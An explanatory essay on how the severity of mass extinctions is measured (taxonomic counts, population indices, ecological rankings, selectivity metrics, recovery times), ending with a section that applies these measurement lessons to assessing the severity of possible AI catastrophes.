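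Wiens and Saban also found that the rate of genus extinctions peaked around 1900 and then fell. Ceballos and Ehrlich had concluded that extinctions were accelerating, but they used a running total, which can never go down. If a region loses ten genera in one decade, five in the next and two in the third, the total climbs from 10 to 15 to 17 while the rate falls by 80%. Delays in declaring recent extinctions may explain some of the apparent slowdown, but Wiens and Saban think they are unlikely to explain a decline lasting more than a century. Their evidence on whether extinctions are accelerating is better than Ceballos and Ehrlich's.

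### Which disagreements are about facts?

Many of the figures in this dispute seem to conflict because they measure different things.

| What is measured | Higher figure | Lower figure | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal genera lost | 11% in about 130,000 years | 1.6% since 1500 | Start date |
| Vertebrate genera lost since 1500 | 1.6% of bird genera | 0.08% of ray-finned fish genera | Group sampled |
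| Mollusc species listed as extinct | 4.6% of those assessed with enough data | 0.4% of all known species | Denominator |
| Genus extinctions since 1900 | Total still rising | Rate falling | Total or rate |
| Time until 75% of species are lost | 240–540 years | 4,450–11,330 years | Which threatened species die out, and how fast |
| All known species lost since 1500 | 7.5–13% | 0.04% | Unrecorded extinctions |

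Only the last row shows a dispute about how many species have died out. In the other rows, both figures can be correct if readers know what each measures.

The start date matters because humans were probably causing extinctions long before 1500. Hatfield and colleagues begin their count about 130,000 years ago and find that about 155 of 1,400 mammal genera have disappeared from the wild. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) reports that at least 351 mammal species were lost in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500. A study that starts in 1500 leaves out more than three-quarters of those losses.

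Counting genera instead of species also affects the result. The 351 lost species are about 6% of the mammal species in that count, but 11% of the genera were lost. In fossil studies, the share of genera lost is normally smaller than the share of species lost. Wiens and Saban cite earlier work that found bird and mammal extinctions have fallen disproportionately on genera with few species, which helps explain the reversal. Birds have about 4.6 species per genus and amphibians 14.5, so the same number of species extinctions will usually eliminate more bird genera. Some of the difference in species per genus reflects how taxonomists divided the groups.

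The choice of denominator changes the percentage of molluscs counted as extinct by a factor of almost 13. The Red List had 299 extinct molluscs among 6,559 species assessed with enough data. Dividing 299 by all 83,584 known molluscs gives the lower percentage, but it treats every unassessed species as if it were alive, and Cowie and colleagues reject that method. Dividing by assessed species can overstate extinction, because assessors may favour species that are already in trouble. For example, IUCN listed six species in one family of water beetles as extinct, one of which has since been found alive. It had assessed only 24 of the family's about 4,000 species, so these listings don't show that a quarter of the family is extinct.

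A random sample avoids both errors, which makes the snail study the strongest part of the case for unrecorded extinctions. Combined with negligible losses at sea, it implies that 4–7% of all mollusc species have died out. Extrapolating from snails to other invertebrates is much less reliable. Most molluscs listed as extinct are land snails from oceanic islands, and more mobile animals, such as butterflies and dragonflies, seem to have suffered fewer losses. Wiens and Saban found that only 0.16% of assessed insect genera were extinct, but IUCN had assessed just 2,532 of 89,311. Neither side has good data on insects, which make up about half of all known species. Random samples of insects, checked as carefully as the snails, would do more to settle the factual dispute than further analysis of the Red List.

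Even the highest estimate, 13%, is far below 75%. Judging whether the present crisis will become a mass extinction therefore depends mostly on forecasts, which vary enormously. Barnosky and colleagues' longer range, 4,450 to 11,330 years, assumes that only critically endangered species die out, that this takes 500 years instead of 100, and that losses then continue at the same rate. A column in The Spectator describes another paper, criticised by Wiens and his colleagues, that puts the 75% mark 3.6 million years away. Stuart Pimm, a conservation biologist, told *Popular Science* (Leffer, 2025) that the future is unknown and that much can still be done to prevent extinctions. Wiens objects to the label "mass extinction", but he still expects that 12–40% of species could disappear over the next century.

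In the most careful comparison with the past, Hatfield and colleagues conclude that human-caused extinctions fall far short of the end-Cretaceous event but have probably exceeded most others in the 66 million years since. The possible exception is the transition between the Eocene and Oligocene epochs, about 34 million years ago, for which the evidence is poor. They also found that nearly all projections include many more extinctions, but none reaches 75% of species under currently known threats. Reaching 75% would require high extinction rates to continue even after every species now threatened had gone extinct.

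They also warn that modern and fossil counts don't cover the same kinds of life. Paleontologists identified the Big Five mainly from marine invertebrates, while Cowie and colleagues find no evidence of a comparable extinction crisis in today's seas. Nearly 30% of tetrapod species live in places where they have little chance of becoming fossils. A future paleontologist would miss many of the island extinctions that dominate the modern record, so including them in a comparison with the Big Five makes the present look relatively worse.

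The published replies were partly about the consequences of the debate. The Spectator (2025) quotes Cowie's argument that playing down a sixth mass extinction helps people who would be happy to let it happen. Wiens and Saban answered him and his colleagues in *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (2025). Cowie's concern may be a reason for care in public statements, but it is not evidence about how many species have died out.

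In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, Ceballos called the new study largely a matter of semantics, and Ehrlich said that species counts mean nothing if insects dwindle to one small population of each species. Wiens and Saban also doubt that a genus count measures damage to ecosystems, since losing a genus from one archipelago would presumably have little effect worldwide. They used this point to reject the warning about civilisation, whereas Ehrlich used it to argue for measuring population declines. Ehrlich's argument resembles that of Hull and her co-authors, and it depends on reliable abundance data.

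### The problems with population data

The best-known measure of wildlife abundance is the Living Planet Index, which the conservation organisation WWF and the Zoological Society of London produce. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the average decline in monitored vertebrate populations at 73% between 1970 and 2022. Headlines often misreport this as a loss of 73% of wildlife or a decline in 73% of species, as Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50% were declining, 43% were increasing and 7% were stable.

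An average can fall so far because the index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the changes together and takes a root. Suppose ten populations have 1,000 animals each. Nine don't change and the tenth falls to a single animal. That population is now 0.001 times its original size, and the tenth root of 0.001 is about 0.5, so the average decline is about 50% even though 9,001 of the 10,000 animals are still alive.

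The same method can hide a large loss. If one population of a million animals halves while nine populations of 100 animals double, the geometric mean rises by 74%, although about half of all the animals are gone. This is a serious problem for measuring mass rarity, which depends on what happens to the most abundant species. The real index gives some populations more weight than others, but Ritchie stresses that it still doesn't show how many individuals have disappeared.

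Monitoring is also uneven. The index covers only vertebrates, so it omits the insects in Ehrlich's example and the clams and corals that worried Darroch. Few of its data series go back to 1970, and many are short or have gaps. A population that was already depleted when monitoring began will look stable if it stays depleted.

New data can change the Living Planet Index's whole trend, including its estimates for past decades. The reported decline rose from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in 2024, but Ritchie attributes almost none of the difference to recent losses. The compilers had added populations and removed species living outside their native range. For 2026 they increased the number of African species by 38% because earlier editions had covered the continent poorly. WWF-New Zealand's *Your Living Planet Report* gives a statistical range of 67–78% for the 2024 figure, but such a range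 cannot account for the kinds of animals the index excludes.

Population declines can also reverse. Pilcher (2026) reports in *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"* that the number of wild tigers has risen by more than 70% in 15 years, and that green sea turtles and Atlantic bluefin tuna are no longer listed as endangered. Extinction counts fall only when someone finds a survivor, as happened with two genera that Wiens and Saban removed from their list. A recovery in abundance doesn't mean the earlier decline was recorded in error, and it may be far from complete. A population that falls by 90% and then grows by 70% is still at 17% of its original size.

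Some rare species won't recover. The evolutionary biologist Sarah Otto described them to Leffer as the "living dead" because their numbers are so small and their habitats so fragmented that they are likely to die out. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt. Researchers can't tell from a population count alone whether a species is in that position or could recover as the tiger has. They also need to know what is causing the decline and whether anyone can stop it.

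## Why do ecological measures rank the same extinctions differently?

A hypothetical sea floor has 12 genera of animals. Three build reefs, three filter food from the water, three burrow through the mud and three hunt. One possible extinction kills two genera of each kind, and another kills only the three reef builders. The first removes 67% of the genera and the second 25%, but only the second eliminates one of the four ways of life, reef building.

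A genus count ranks the first extinction as worse. If the reef builders were never numerous, a count of individuals would probably give the same ranking. Ranking by ecological severity, meaning how much an extinction changed the structure and functioning of ecosystems, could reverse that order. But ecological change has no natural unit, so paleobiologists at first had to rely on expert judgement.

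### Grading ecological change by level

In 1997, the paleontologists Mary Droser, David Bottjer and Peter Sheehan proposed sorting ecological changes in the fossil record into four levels, from largest to smallest:

1. A whole ecosystem appears or disappears, as when life first spread onto land.
2. The structure of an existing ecosystem changes. For example, animal-built reefs vanish, or a different large group comes to dominate the sea floor.
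3. Types of community come and go within a structure that otherwise stays the same. For example, animals may stop feeding at some heights above the sea floor.
4. Individual communities change, often because similar species replace the old ones.

In 2000, Mary Droser, David Bottjer, Peter Sheehan and George McGhee compared the end-Ordovician and Late Devonian extinctions, which removed almost the same share of marine families (about 22% and 21%). They found that the end-Ordovician extinction caused little lasting ecological change, while the Late Devonian extinction restructured much of the marine ecosystem.

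*Ecological ranking of Phanerozoic biodiversity crises* (McGhee, Sheehan and colleagues, 2004) extended the comparison to all of the Big Five. It ranked the end-Cretaceous extinction second in ecological severity but mildest by loss of taxa. The end-Ordovician ranked last in ecological severity because glaciation destroyed much of the sea's diversity without eliminating any key groups or evolutionary traits. The paleontologist Andrew Knoll, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Ranking Extinctions by Ecological Impact*, said that a reef after the end-Ordovician extinction still looked "tolerably like" one before it. McGhee and colleagues concluded that the ecological importance of the species in an ecosystem matters at least as much as their number.

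The end-Ordovician extinction, always last among the Big Five, has since moved further down the list as more crises were added. In 2012, the same researchers placed it sixth, below the Serpukhovian crisis of about 325 million years ago, which killed a much smaller share of genera. *A new ecological-severity ranking of major Phanerozoic biodiversity crises* (McGhee, Clapham and colleagues, 2013) then added the Capitanian (end-Guadalupian) crisis above the Serpukhovian and ranked the end-Ordovician equal to the Famennian crisis at the end of the Devonian.

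### Taxonomic and ecological rankings side by side

*On the causes of mass extinctions* (Bond and Grasby, 2017) lists four rankings by share of marine genera lost alongside the 2013 ecological ranking. The table shows where each crisis ranks among the largest since the start of the Ordovician.

| Crisis | Genera: Sepkoski, 1996 | Genera: Bambach and others, 2004 | Genera: McGhee and others, 2013 | Genera: Stanley, 2016 | Ecological severity, 2013 |
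|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Permian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End-Ordovician | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 (tied) |
| End-Triassic | 4 | 5 | 2 | left out | 3 |
| End-Cretaceous | 5 | 4 | 5 (tied) | 3 | 2 |
| Late Devonian (Frasnian–Famennian) | 6 | 6 | 5 (tied) | 5 | 4 |
| Capitanian | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Serpukhovian | 10 (tied) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The taxonomic rankings disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with the ecological one. The end-Triassic extinction removed 33% of genera in one compilation and 73% in another. In 2004, McGhee and his co-authors called the end-Cretaceous the most striking case of a mismatch between taxonomic and ecological severity, because it was last of five on one list and second on the other. In Stanley's data, it comes third by genera lost, so most of the mismatch disappears. (Stanley left out the end-Triassic because its timing and extinction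 record are disputed, so the end-Cretaceous might otherwise have come fourth.)

Whether the Capitanian extinction seems to have done more or less ecological damage than its loss of genera would suggest depends on the source used for that loss. The 2013 figures put it at 25%, which makes the damage look surprisingly large, in line with the change in abundance that Clapham found. Sepkoski's figure was 47%, which makes the damage look slightly smaller than expected.

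The end-Ordovician extinction is a much stronger example, because all four compilations rank it second or third by genera lost. Calculating rank correlations with and without it shows how much the case for a general mismatch depends on this one event. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. For the Big Five, the correlation between Sepkoski's order and the ecological order is only 0.3, but removing the end-Ordovician raises it to 0.8. With Bambach's figures, removing it raises the correlation from 0.4 to 1. Four or five events are too few for firm statistics, but one unusual extinction clearly accounts for most of the disagreement.

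Racki counted only two mass extinctions because he required an event to qualify separately as a biodiversity crisis and an ecological crisis. Using separate tests avoids having to decide how much ecological damage is equivalent to a given loss of genera, but each test still needs a threshold.

### Counting ways of life

Ranks show the order of extinctions by severity, but not how much worse one was than another. The end-Permian could be slightly worse than the end-Cretaceous or ten times worse, and the ranking would be the same. Christie (2011), in *Does Ecological Change Scale with Percent Extinction?*, noted that this makes it hard to test whether ecological damage scales with the share of genera lost.

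Christie instead sorted the same fossils twice, once into genera and once into guilds. A guild is a group of species that use similar resources in a similar way, whether or not they are related. Researchers have to infer an extinct animal's guild from the shape of its fossil. Christie compared three extinctions in the eastern United States: the end-Ordovician, the Late Devonian and a smaller regional one about 455 million years ago.

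Christie, Holland and Bush (2013) concluded in *Contrasting the ecological and taxonomic consequences of extinction* that the end-Ordovician brought the largest change in genera and the Late Devonian the largest change in ways of life. This conclusion, based on fossil counts, supports the experts' ranking, but the results in the 2011 thesis varied by statistical method. Two of three methods put the Late Devonian first for ecological change, while the third, which compared how individuals were distributed among guilds, showed a similar amount of change in both extinctions. One method also put the Late Devonian first for change in genera.

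The data came from a single region, and Christie could not separate the early Silurian samples by water depth as he had the Ordovician ones. Some of the change he measured across the Ordovician–Silurian boundary may therefore reflect different habitats.

### Replacing judgement with a calculation

Muscente and colleagues objected that ecological changes don't form a natural hierarchy, and that experts who assign them to levels can reach inconsistent results. They built a network from the Paleobiology Database, in which each genus is a point and a link joins any two genera found in the same fossil collection. An algorithm divided the 26,525 genera into groups with many more links inside them than chance would produce. Almost all the genera fell into five large groups, which dominated the sea one after another.

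The severity metric "total swing" measures how much the groups' shares of diversity change during a geological stage. It is half the sum of the changes in percentage points, ignoring plus and minus signs. If three groups go from 60%, 30% and 10% of genera to 20%, 70% and 10%, the changes are 40, 40 and 0, so the total swing is 40 points. Dividing by two avoids counting each shift twice, since one group's gain is another's loss.

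Among the Big Five, the end-Permian ranked first, followed by the end-Cretaceous, the Late Devonian, the end-Triassic and the end-Ordovician. This matches the experts' ranking except that the Late Devonian and end-Triassic are swapped. Muscente and his co-authors think earlier rankings underestimated the Devonian crisis, in which one group of communities replaced another over about 50 million years. The corresponding changes around the end-Permian and end-Cretaceous took about 10 million years.

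The method still requires judgement. When Muscente's team repeated the analysis with orders, which are larger groupings than families, they found three main groups instead of five, and the end-Triassic moved ahead of the end-Cretaceous. Another network analysis, *A multiscale view of the Phanerozoic fossil record reveals the three major biotic transitions*, divides marine life into four. The end-Permian and end-Ordovician kept the same ranks whether the team used genera, families or orders. But the end-Ordovician did reorganise reef communities, a change that is largely hidden in the results for all marine life.

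A more basic problem with using total swing to measure harm is that it counts change in either direction, so an improvement can score as high as damage. At the genus and family levels, the largest swing in the whole record came from the Great Ordovician Biodiversification Event, when marine life became far more diverse. Anyone using total swing to measure damage needs to show separately that the change was for the worse.

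### Size times selectivity

Bush, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for the integrated analysis of the magnitude, selectivity, and biotic effects*, found a way to separate the size of an extinction from how unevenly it struck. For each group of animals, they define the loss, q, as the natural logarithm of the number of genera before the extinction divided by the number that survived:

q = ln(before ÷ after)

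A group with no losses has a q of 0. A group that falls from 1,000 genera to 368 has a q of 1, and one that falls from 1,000 to 135 has a q of 2. Each additional unit of q divides the number of survivors by about 2.72. Logarithms are convenient here because groups with the same q shrink by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change.

The magnitude of the extinction, M, is the mean of the groups' losses:

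M = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) ÷ n

Subtracting M from a group's q shows how much worse or better that group did than the average. If every difference is zero, the extinction has made life less diverse without changing its make-up. The change in composition, C, is the typical size of these differences, which is the standard deviation of the losses:

C = √[((q₁ − M)² + … + (qₙ − M)²) ÷ n]

Selectivity, S, is the change in composition relative to the magnitude:

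S = C ÷ M, and therefore C = S × M

Geometrically, if each group's diversity also has its own logarithmic axis, an extinction is an arrow from the old position to the new one. The part of the arrow along the diagonal, the direction in which all groups shrink by the same proportion, has length √n × M, and the part at right angles to the diagonal has length √n × C. S is the tangent of the angle between the arrow and the diagonal, so a more selective extinction points further from the diagonal.

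Bush and colleagues give an example of two groups of equal size, with losses of 1 and 2. The mean loss is 1.5, and each loss differs from it by 0.5, so C is 0.5 and S is one-third. The table compares this case with two others, assuming each group starts with 1,000 genera.

| | Losses (q) | Survivors | Share of all genera lost | M | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even extinction | 1.5 and 1.5 | 223 and 223 | 78% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
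| Bush and colleagues' example | 1 and 2 | 368 and 135 | 75% | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Small, selective extinction | 0 and 1 | 1,000 and 368 | 32% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The even extinction kills the most genera and leaves the balance between the two groups unchanged. The small extinction kills fewer than half as many genera as the middle one but changes the balance by the same amount, leaving one group 2.72 times as diverse as the other in both cases.

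The equation is true by definition, because S is defined as C divided by M. It can't show whether large extinctions usually change life more than small ones. That depends on how much selectivity varies in the fossil record.

### Are mass extinctions more selective?

Bush and his co-authors calculated M, S and C for 56 intervals, using six phyla, the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom: arthropods, brachiopods (two-shelled animals that resemble clams), chordates, cnidarians such as corals, echinoderms such as starfish, and molluscs. Mass extinctions were not statistically significantly more selective than ordinary intervals. They changed the balance among phyla more because they were larger.

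Taxonomic and ecological severity appear to be at least partly related. Across all intervals, magnitude accounted for 45% of the variation in compositional change, and selectivity accounted for 24%. Magnitude's share rose to 73% when the researchers left out two exceptions, the end-Ordovician and the Early Triassic. The end-Ordovician extinction had very low selectivity, so it changed composition little for its magnitude. The Early Triassic was so selective that it had the highest C of all, although that estimate is very uncertain because few genera were alive.

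Among the Big Five alone, magnitude accounted for only 28% of the variation. Bush and colleagues attribute the weaker relationship to the narrow range of magnitudes. Similarly, height predicts little about who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. Earlier rankings compared only major crises and left out ordinary intervals, which made magnitude look less important than it is.

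The choice of groups also affects S. Harper divides marine animals into three great faunas that dominated at different times, and reports that the end-Ordovician extinction removed about 45% of the Cambrian fauna, 30% of the Paleozoic and 5% of the Modern. Putting those losses into the formula gives an S of about 0.67, twice that of the worked example. The extinction was therefore quite uneven across these faunas, though it was nearly even across phyla. Bush and colleagues expect selectivity to look stronger in narrower groups, whose members tolerate a smaller range of conditions.

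The balance among phyla is only a rough guide to how an ecosystem works. The Late Devonian extinction devastated reefs, but the phylum analysis captured little of this damage because it excluded sponges and did not measure changes in ecosystems. The formula also gives every group equal weight, however many genera it has. If a whole group dies out, its q is infinite, and so are M and C. This did not happen to any phylum in the study, but it could happen to a guild, and researchers applying the formula to guilds would most want to measure that loss. Bush and colleagues suggest statistical estimates that stay finite in such cases.

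Events after the extinction can undo or increase the change. In the example with losses of 1 and 2, suppose the larger surviving group then doubles, from 368 to 736 genera, while the smaller one quadruples, from 135 to 540. The ratio between them falls from 2.72 to 1.36. On the logarithmic scale, the recovery has reversed 69% of the extinction's effect.

On average, recoveries from the Big Five extinctions reversed about half of the change among phyla. The recovery from the main Late Devonian extinction reversed almost all of it. After the Famennian crisis, recovery added to the change, because the phyla that had lost most also recovered least. When Bush and colleagues combined extinction and recovery, only the late Permian and Early Triassic produced more change than the Famennian, which the 2013 ecological ranking had placed joint seventh.

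### How functions can outlast species

Functional redundancy means that several species do the same job, so the job still gets done if one of them disappears. The sea floor with 12 genera could lose any one of them without losing a way of life. The extinction that killed two genera of each kind left only one for each way of life, so any further loss would end a way of life. A list of surviving functions would show no damage from that extinction, even though it removed all of the ecosystem's redundancy.

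Something like this seems to have happened in the end-Permian extinction. *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery following the Permian-Triassic mass extinction* (Nicholls, Wignall and colleagues, 2026) reviews global studies which found that only a few broad modes of life disappeared, even though most marine animal species died out. Researchers have found the same pattern in the end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous extinctions. They call the survivors a "skeleton crew" because almost every mode of life still had some species, but few had a backup species.

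The end-Permian extinction comes first in every ranking in the table above, including the ecological one, but it would look mild on a metric that counted only the modes of life lost. "Ecological severity" therefore covers which functions remain, how many species perform each one, and which animals dominate, and an extinction can be severe by one of these measures and mild by another.

For *Taxonomic and ecologic transitions in Triassic marine bivalve communities*, Miao, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected fossils in South China and analysed global records of 654 bivalve genera from the Middle Permian to the Early Jurassic. They classified each genus by where it lived, whether it moved and how it fed. In both datasets, the number of taxa varied substantially while ecological diversity stayed fairly stable.

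Stability does not rule out harm. Miao and colleagues found that taxonomic diversity recovered early in the Early Triassic, but ecological diversity did not recover fully until the Middle Triassic. The South China fossils are all Triassic, so the evidence for what persisted across the extinction comes from the global records. Bivalves also survived better than many other animals, including trilobites, which disappeared altogether.

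Broad categories can make functions look more durable than they were. If "attached filter feeder" is one mode of life, it counts as surviving as long as one such species remains, even if the dense communities these animals once formed have gone. Nicholls and colleagues consider the usual categories arguably too broad and warn that global totals hide differences between regions. A global total still includes a function that survives in only one ocean, although its survival there does nothing for ecosystems in other oceans.

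### How long did recovery take?

How long life took to recover from the end-Permian extinction depends heavily on what had to return. The table uses dates from Nicholls and colleagues' review. Where the review gives only a geological interval, the table gives that interval as an approximate time since the extinction.

| What had to return | When it returned | Time since the extinction |
|---|---|---|
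| Communities with several levels of predators and prey | Earliest Triassic, at some sites | About a million years or less |
| Number of genera, corrected for uneven sampling | Middle Triassic | About 5 million years |
| Reefs and top predators | Later part of the first Middle Triassic stage | 8–10 million years |
| Earlier balance among modes of life | Late Triassic | At least 15 million years |
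| Number of genera in Sepkoski's compendium, uncorrected | Middle Jurassic | At least 77 million years |

The first and third rows come from competing accounts of the recovery. In the older account, ecosystems rebuilt from the bottom up, starting with simple communities of plankton and grazers and regaining large predators only millions of years later. But paleontologists have found scattered evidence of complex communities from every part of the Early Triassic. Nicholls and colleagues point out that these communities had predators but few species at the lower levels. Swimming animals such as ammonoids (squid relatives with coiled shells) were diverse, but life on the sea floor was not. Judged only by the presence of predators, the ecosystem would count as recovered, even though it still had little redundancy.

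Part of the delay may have come from later conditions and had little to do with how many species died. Heat and lack of oxygen persisted after the extinction, and a few million years later tropical seas warmed to more than 38 °C, causing another crisis. A long recovery can therefore reflect severe initial losses, continuing harmful conditions or new shocks that kept interrupting it. Nicholls and colleagues regard these explanations as compatible, and recovery time alone can't distinguish between them.

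Animals fixed to the surface of the sea floor dominated many communities before the extinction, but animals that moved or burrowed increasingly replaced them afterwards. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that "restructuring" may describe this better than "recovery", because the new ecosystems became diverse and stable without returning to their earlier form.

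## Which lessons from extinctions carry over to AI catastrophes?

Paleobiologists and AI risk assessors both have to measure large losses that have several dimensions, so an analogy between extinctions and AI catastrophes can support conclusions about measurement. The extinction of the trilobites is not evidence of what an AI system will do or how many people it might kill, so conclusions about causes and probabilities need other evidence.

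### Who has made the comparison before?

Most earlier writers compared extinctions with AI to argue about causes. A forum post, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, points to the large mammals that disappeared soon after humans reached new continents, and warns that superintelligent AI could be a similar threat to humans. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence tends to endanger the species that has it, and that building it into machines may repeat the pattern. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* uses past extinctions to support a sceptical view, noting that the spread of plants may have helped cause the Late Devonian extinction, so a cause of extinction need not be more intelligent than its victims. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, cautions that biological causes of extinction may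 differ from AI-related ones.

In *Things usually end slowly*, Ollie argues from the Big Five mass extinctions and fallen empires that people should expect a catastrophe to unfold over years to millennia unless they have strong evidence otherwise. Ollie concedes that a mass extinction involves most species on Earth, while "we're just one", and commenters objected that AI works too differently for the comparison to hold. Some of the durations are also doubtful. Ollie says the end-Ordovician extinction lasted about 30 million years, but Harper puts it at about two million.

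None of the writers discussed here uses the disputes over extinction metrics to choose a severity metric for AI. Marshall comes closest on measurement, comparing extinction rates with human death tolls. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and AI side by side, but as possible causes of human extinction.

### Steinhardt's two reference classes

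A reference class is a set of past events used to estimate how often similar events might happen in the future. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses two in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*: events that killed a significant share of humanity, and extinctions of other species.

For the first class, he combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Only 17 killed at least 1% in under a decade, and all of those were wars, famines or epidemics. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Above 1%, frequency is inversely proportional to severity, so catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity have a rate of about 0.2% a year, or a 5% chance in 25 years.

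That pattern can't continue all the way to extinction, and Steinhardt doesn't extend it that far. For events that kill everyone, it would give a rate of 0.02% a year, or about 60 human extinctions in the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that the annual chance of extinction from causes unrelated to human activity is below 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. He also cites a warning that this figure ignores the fragility of modern civilisation.

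Steinhardt found the second class harder to use because the fossil evidence is indirect and some supposed mass extinctions may be several smaller events. He concentrated on two recent waves of extinction. He reports that the earlier one, between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, killed off 34% of mammals. That figure probably describes a narrower group, such as large mammals, since Andermann, Faurby and colleagues' count implies that only about 6% of mammal species were lost over a longer period.

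Steinhardt used the second class, extinctions, mainly to list causes. Species often die out after meeting a predator, competitor or pathogen that they haven't adapted to and that can survive without them. Human hunters, for example, had other food, so they could wipe out large mammals. Steinhardt sees similar traits in AI, which can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps coordinate in very large groups. He adds ten percentage points for AI to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The ten points are his own judgement and don't come from either class.

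The two classes also use different severity metrics. Steinhardt's background rate of about one extinction per species per million years would give humanity a 0.0025% chance of dying out in 25 years. The 5% figure is 2,000 times larger, but it doesn't conflict with this one because it is the chance that a tenth of the species dies. Neither class would include a takeover that killed nobody.

### Translating the fossil measures

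| Fossil measure | Human counterpart | Example of a loss | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Population | People die | Leaves out survivors who are injured, impoverished or oppressed |
| Number of taxa | Variety of societies, languages and institutions | A language loses its last speaker | Has no agreed unit, and people can revive a language or refound a court |
| Ecological function | What a society can still do | A country can no longer feed its people or hold elections | People disagree about which functions matter |
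| Redundancy | Independent ways of doing the same job | Every bank comes to depend on one AI system | Systems that look independent may share a flaw |
| Selectivity | How unevenly harm falls | One region suffers most of the deaths | Depends on how the assessor divides people into groups |

Three disasters can each be the worst by a different measure. Suppose a country of one million people has ten languages. Nine of them have 1,000 speakers each, with each group on its own small island, and everyone else speaks the tenth. An epidemic that kills 10% of people everywhere causes 100,000 deaths but ends no language. A storm that kills everyone on the nine islands causes 9,000 deaths and ends nine languages. A software fault that stops all payments for a day may kill nobody, but it leaves the whole country unable to buy food.

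The taxonomic measure has to apply to variety within humanity, because it gives an absurd result when applied to humanity as a whole. Human extinction would have a death toll of 100%, but it would remove only about 0.00001% of species, based on the consensus estimate of perhaps 8.7 million that Bocchi and colleagues cite. It would not qualify as a mass extinction under Sepkoski's definition, because it would affect only one group.

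Variety is the hardest of these measures to apply, even within humanity. Linguists disagree about whether two dialects are one language or two, much as taxonomists disagree about species. Marshall also describes "pseudo-extinction", in which a lineage continues but changes enough for paleontologists to give it a new name, so the old one appears to have died out. A count of lost institutions could contain the same error if it included a parliament that had reformed itself under a new constitution.

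The comparison of functions has better support. In an article reposted as *Are we in midst of sixth extinction* (2017), the paleontologist Douglas Erwin, one of Hull's co-authors on mass rarity, compared collapsing food webs with the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Operators should have been able to contain the initial failure easily, but it spread from grid to grid. Erwin considers the two problems mathematically the same. If he is right, the size of the trigger is a poor guide to how severe the collapse will be in either system.

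Social functions might also fail sooner than ecological ones. The science journalist Peter Brannen said on the podcast The Great Simplification that civilisation may be more brittle than the biosphere, so a fairly ordinary climate event could bring down industrial society without causing a mass extinction. This is speculation, but it is a reason to measure social functions directly instead of inferring them from losses of life.

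### Lessons about measurement

The size of an event can depend on how it is measured. The end-Ordovician extinction is the clearest example in the fossil record, and each disaster in the imaginary country is another. A risk assessor who reports only one number has decided that the other dimensions don't matter. Reporting deaths, lost functions and duration separately lets readers challenge that decision.

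A cut-off on a continuum is a choice. In Steinhardt's data, catastrophes become about ten times rarer when the threshold rises from 1% to 10% of humanity, but nothing marks either figure as the point where catastrophe begins. The purpose of a threshold can help to settle where to put it. Erwin, quoted in *I don’t know whether this is cause for optimism or despair* (2017), says that if a sixth mass extinction were really under way, conservation biology would be pointless because it would be too late. A threshold that high is therefore no use for prevention. Bocchi and colleagues likewise call mass extinction the wrong bar for urgent action, because a huge release of carbon about 56 million years ago caused a hothouse climate that nobody would want to live in, but no mass extinction.

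A death rate depends on the length of time over which it is measured. Marshall gives the example of the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, which killed people at an hourly rate rivalling the worst battles in history, although far fewer people died in total. Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills 3,000 people in two hours, while an epidemic kills three million at a steady rate over two years. The attack kills nearly nine times as many people per hour, but the epidemic kills 500 times as many in the first year.

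Bocchi and colleagues recommend correcting for this with "temporal scaling", which estimates what a rate would have been over a different window. When they scale the Big Five to a one-year window, they get about two genera lost per year. That pace can't have lasted, because over the roughly 60,000 years of the end-Permian crisis it would have eliminated about 120,000 genera, nearly four times as many as Sepkoski's entire compendium contains. A rate scaled to a short window describes a burst, so it shouldn't be extrapolated to a whole event. An assessor would make that mistake by multiplying the deaths in the first hour of an AI incident by the incident's length in hours.

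Historical records over-represent losses that are easy to record. Shells fossilise better than soft bodies, and scientists have traditionally collected most fossils in Europe, North America and their colonies. Steinhardt found an apparent jump in human catastrophes in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, which he attributes to better records. Databases of AI harms will likewise record an attack with a date and a list of victims more reliably than a gradual loss of skills or political freedom. Even deaths can be hard to count, and estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic range from 17.4 million to 100 million, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh.

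Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing quantities found in both records. *Time for a mass extinction metrics makeover* (2021), by Christopher Spalding and colleagues, proposes comparing the present with the distant past through measures such as sediment chemistry, which are easier to match across timescales than species counts. Similarly, an AI risk assessor could use hours without electricity, which utilities recorded long before AI systems ran any part of the grid.

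### Judging severity before the event

Paleobiologists measure extinctions that ended millions of years ago, whereas AI risk assessors need to estimate severity before the harm occurs. They can't copy the fossil thresholds, because researchers fitted the 75% threshold to known extinctions and there is no comparable set of AI catastrophes.

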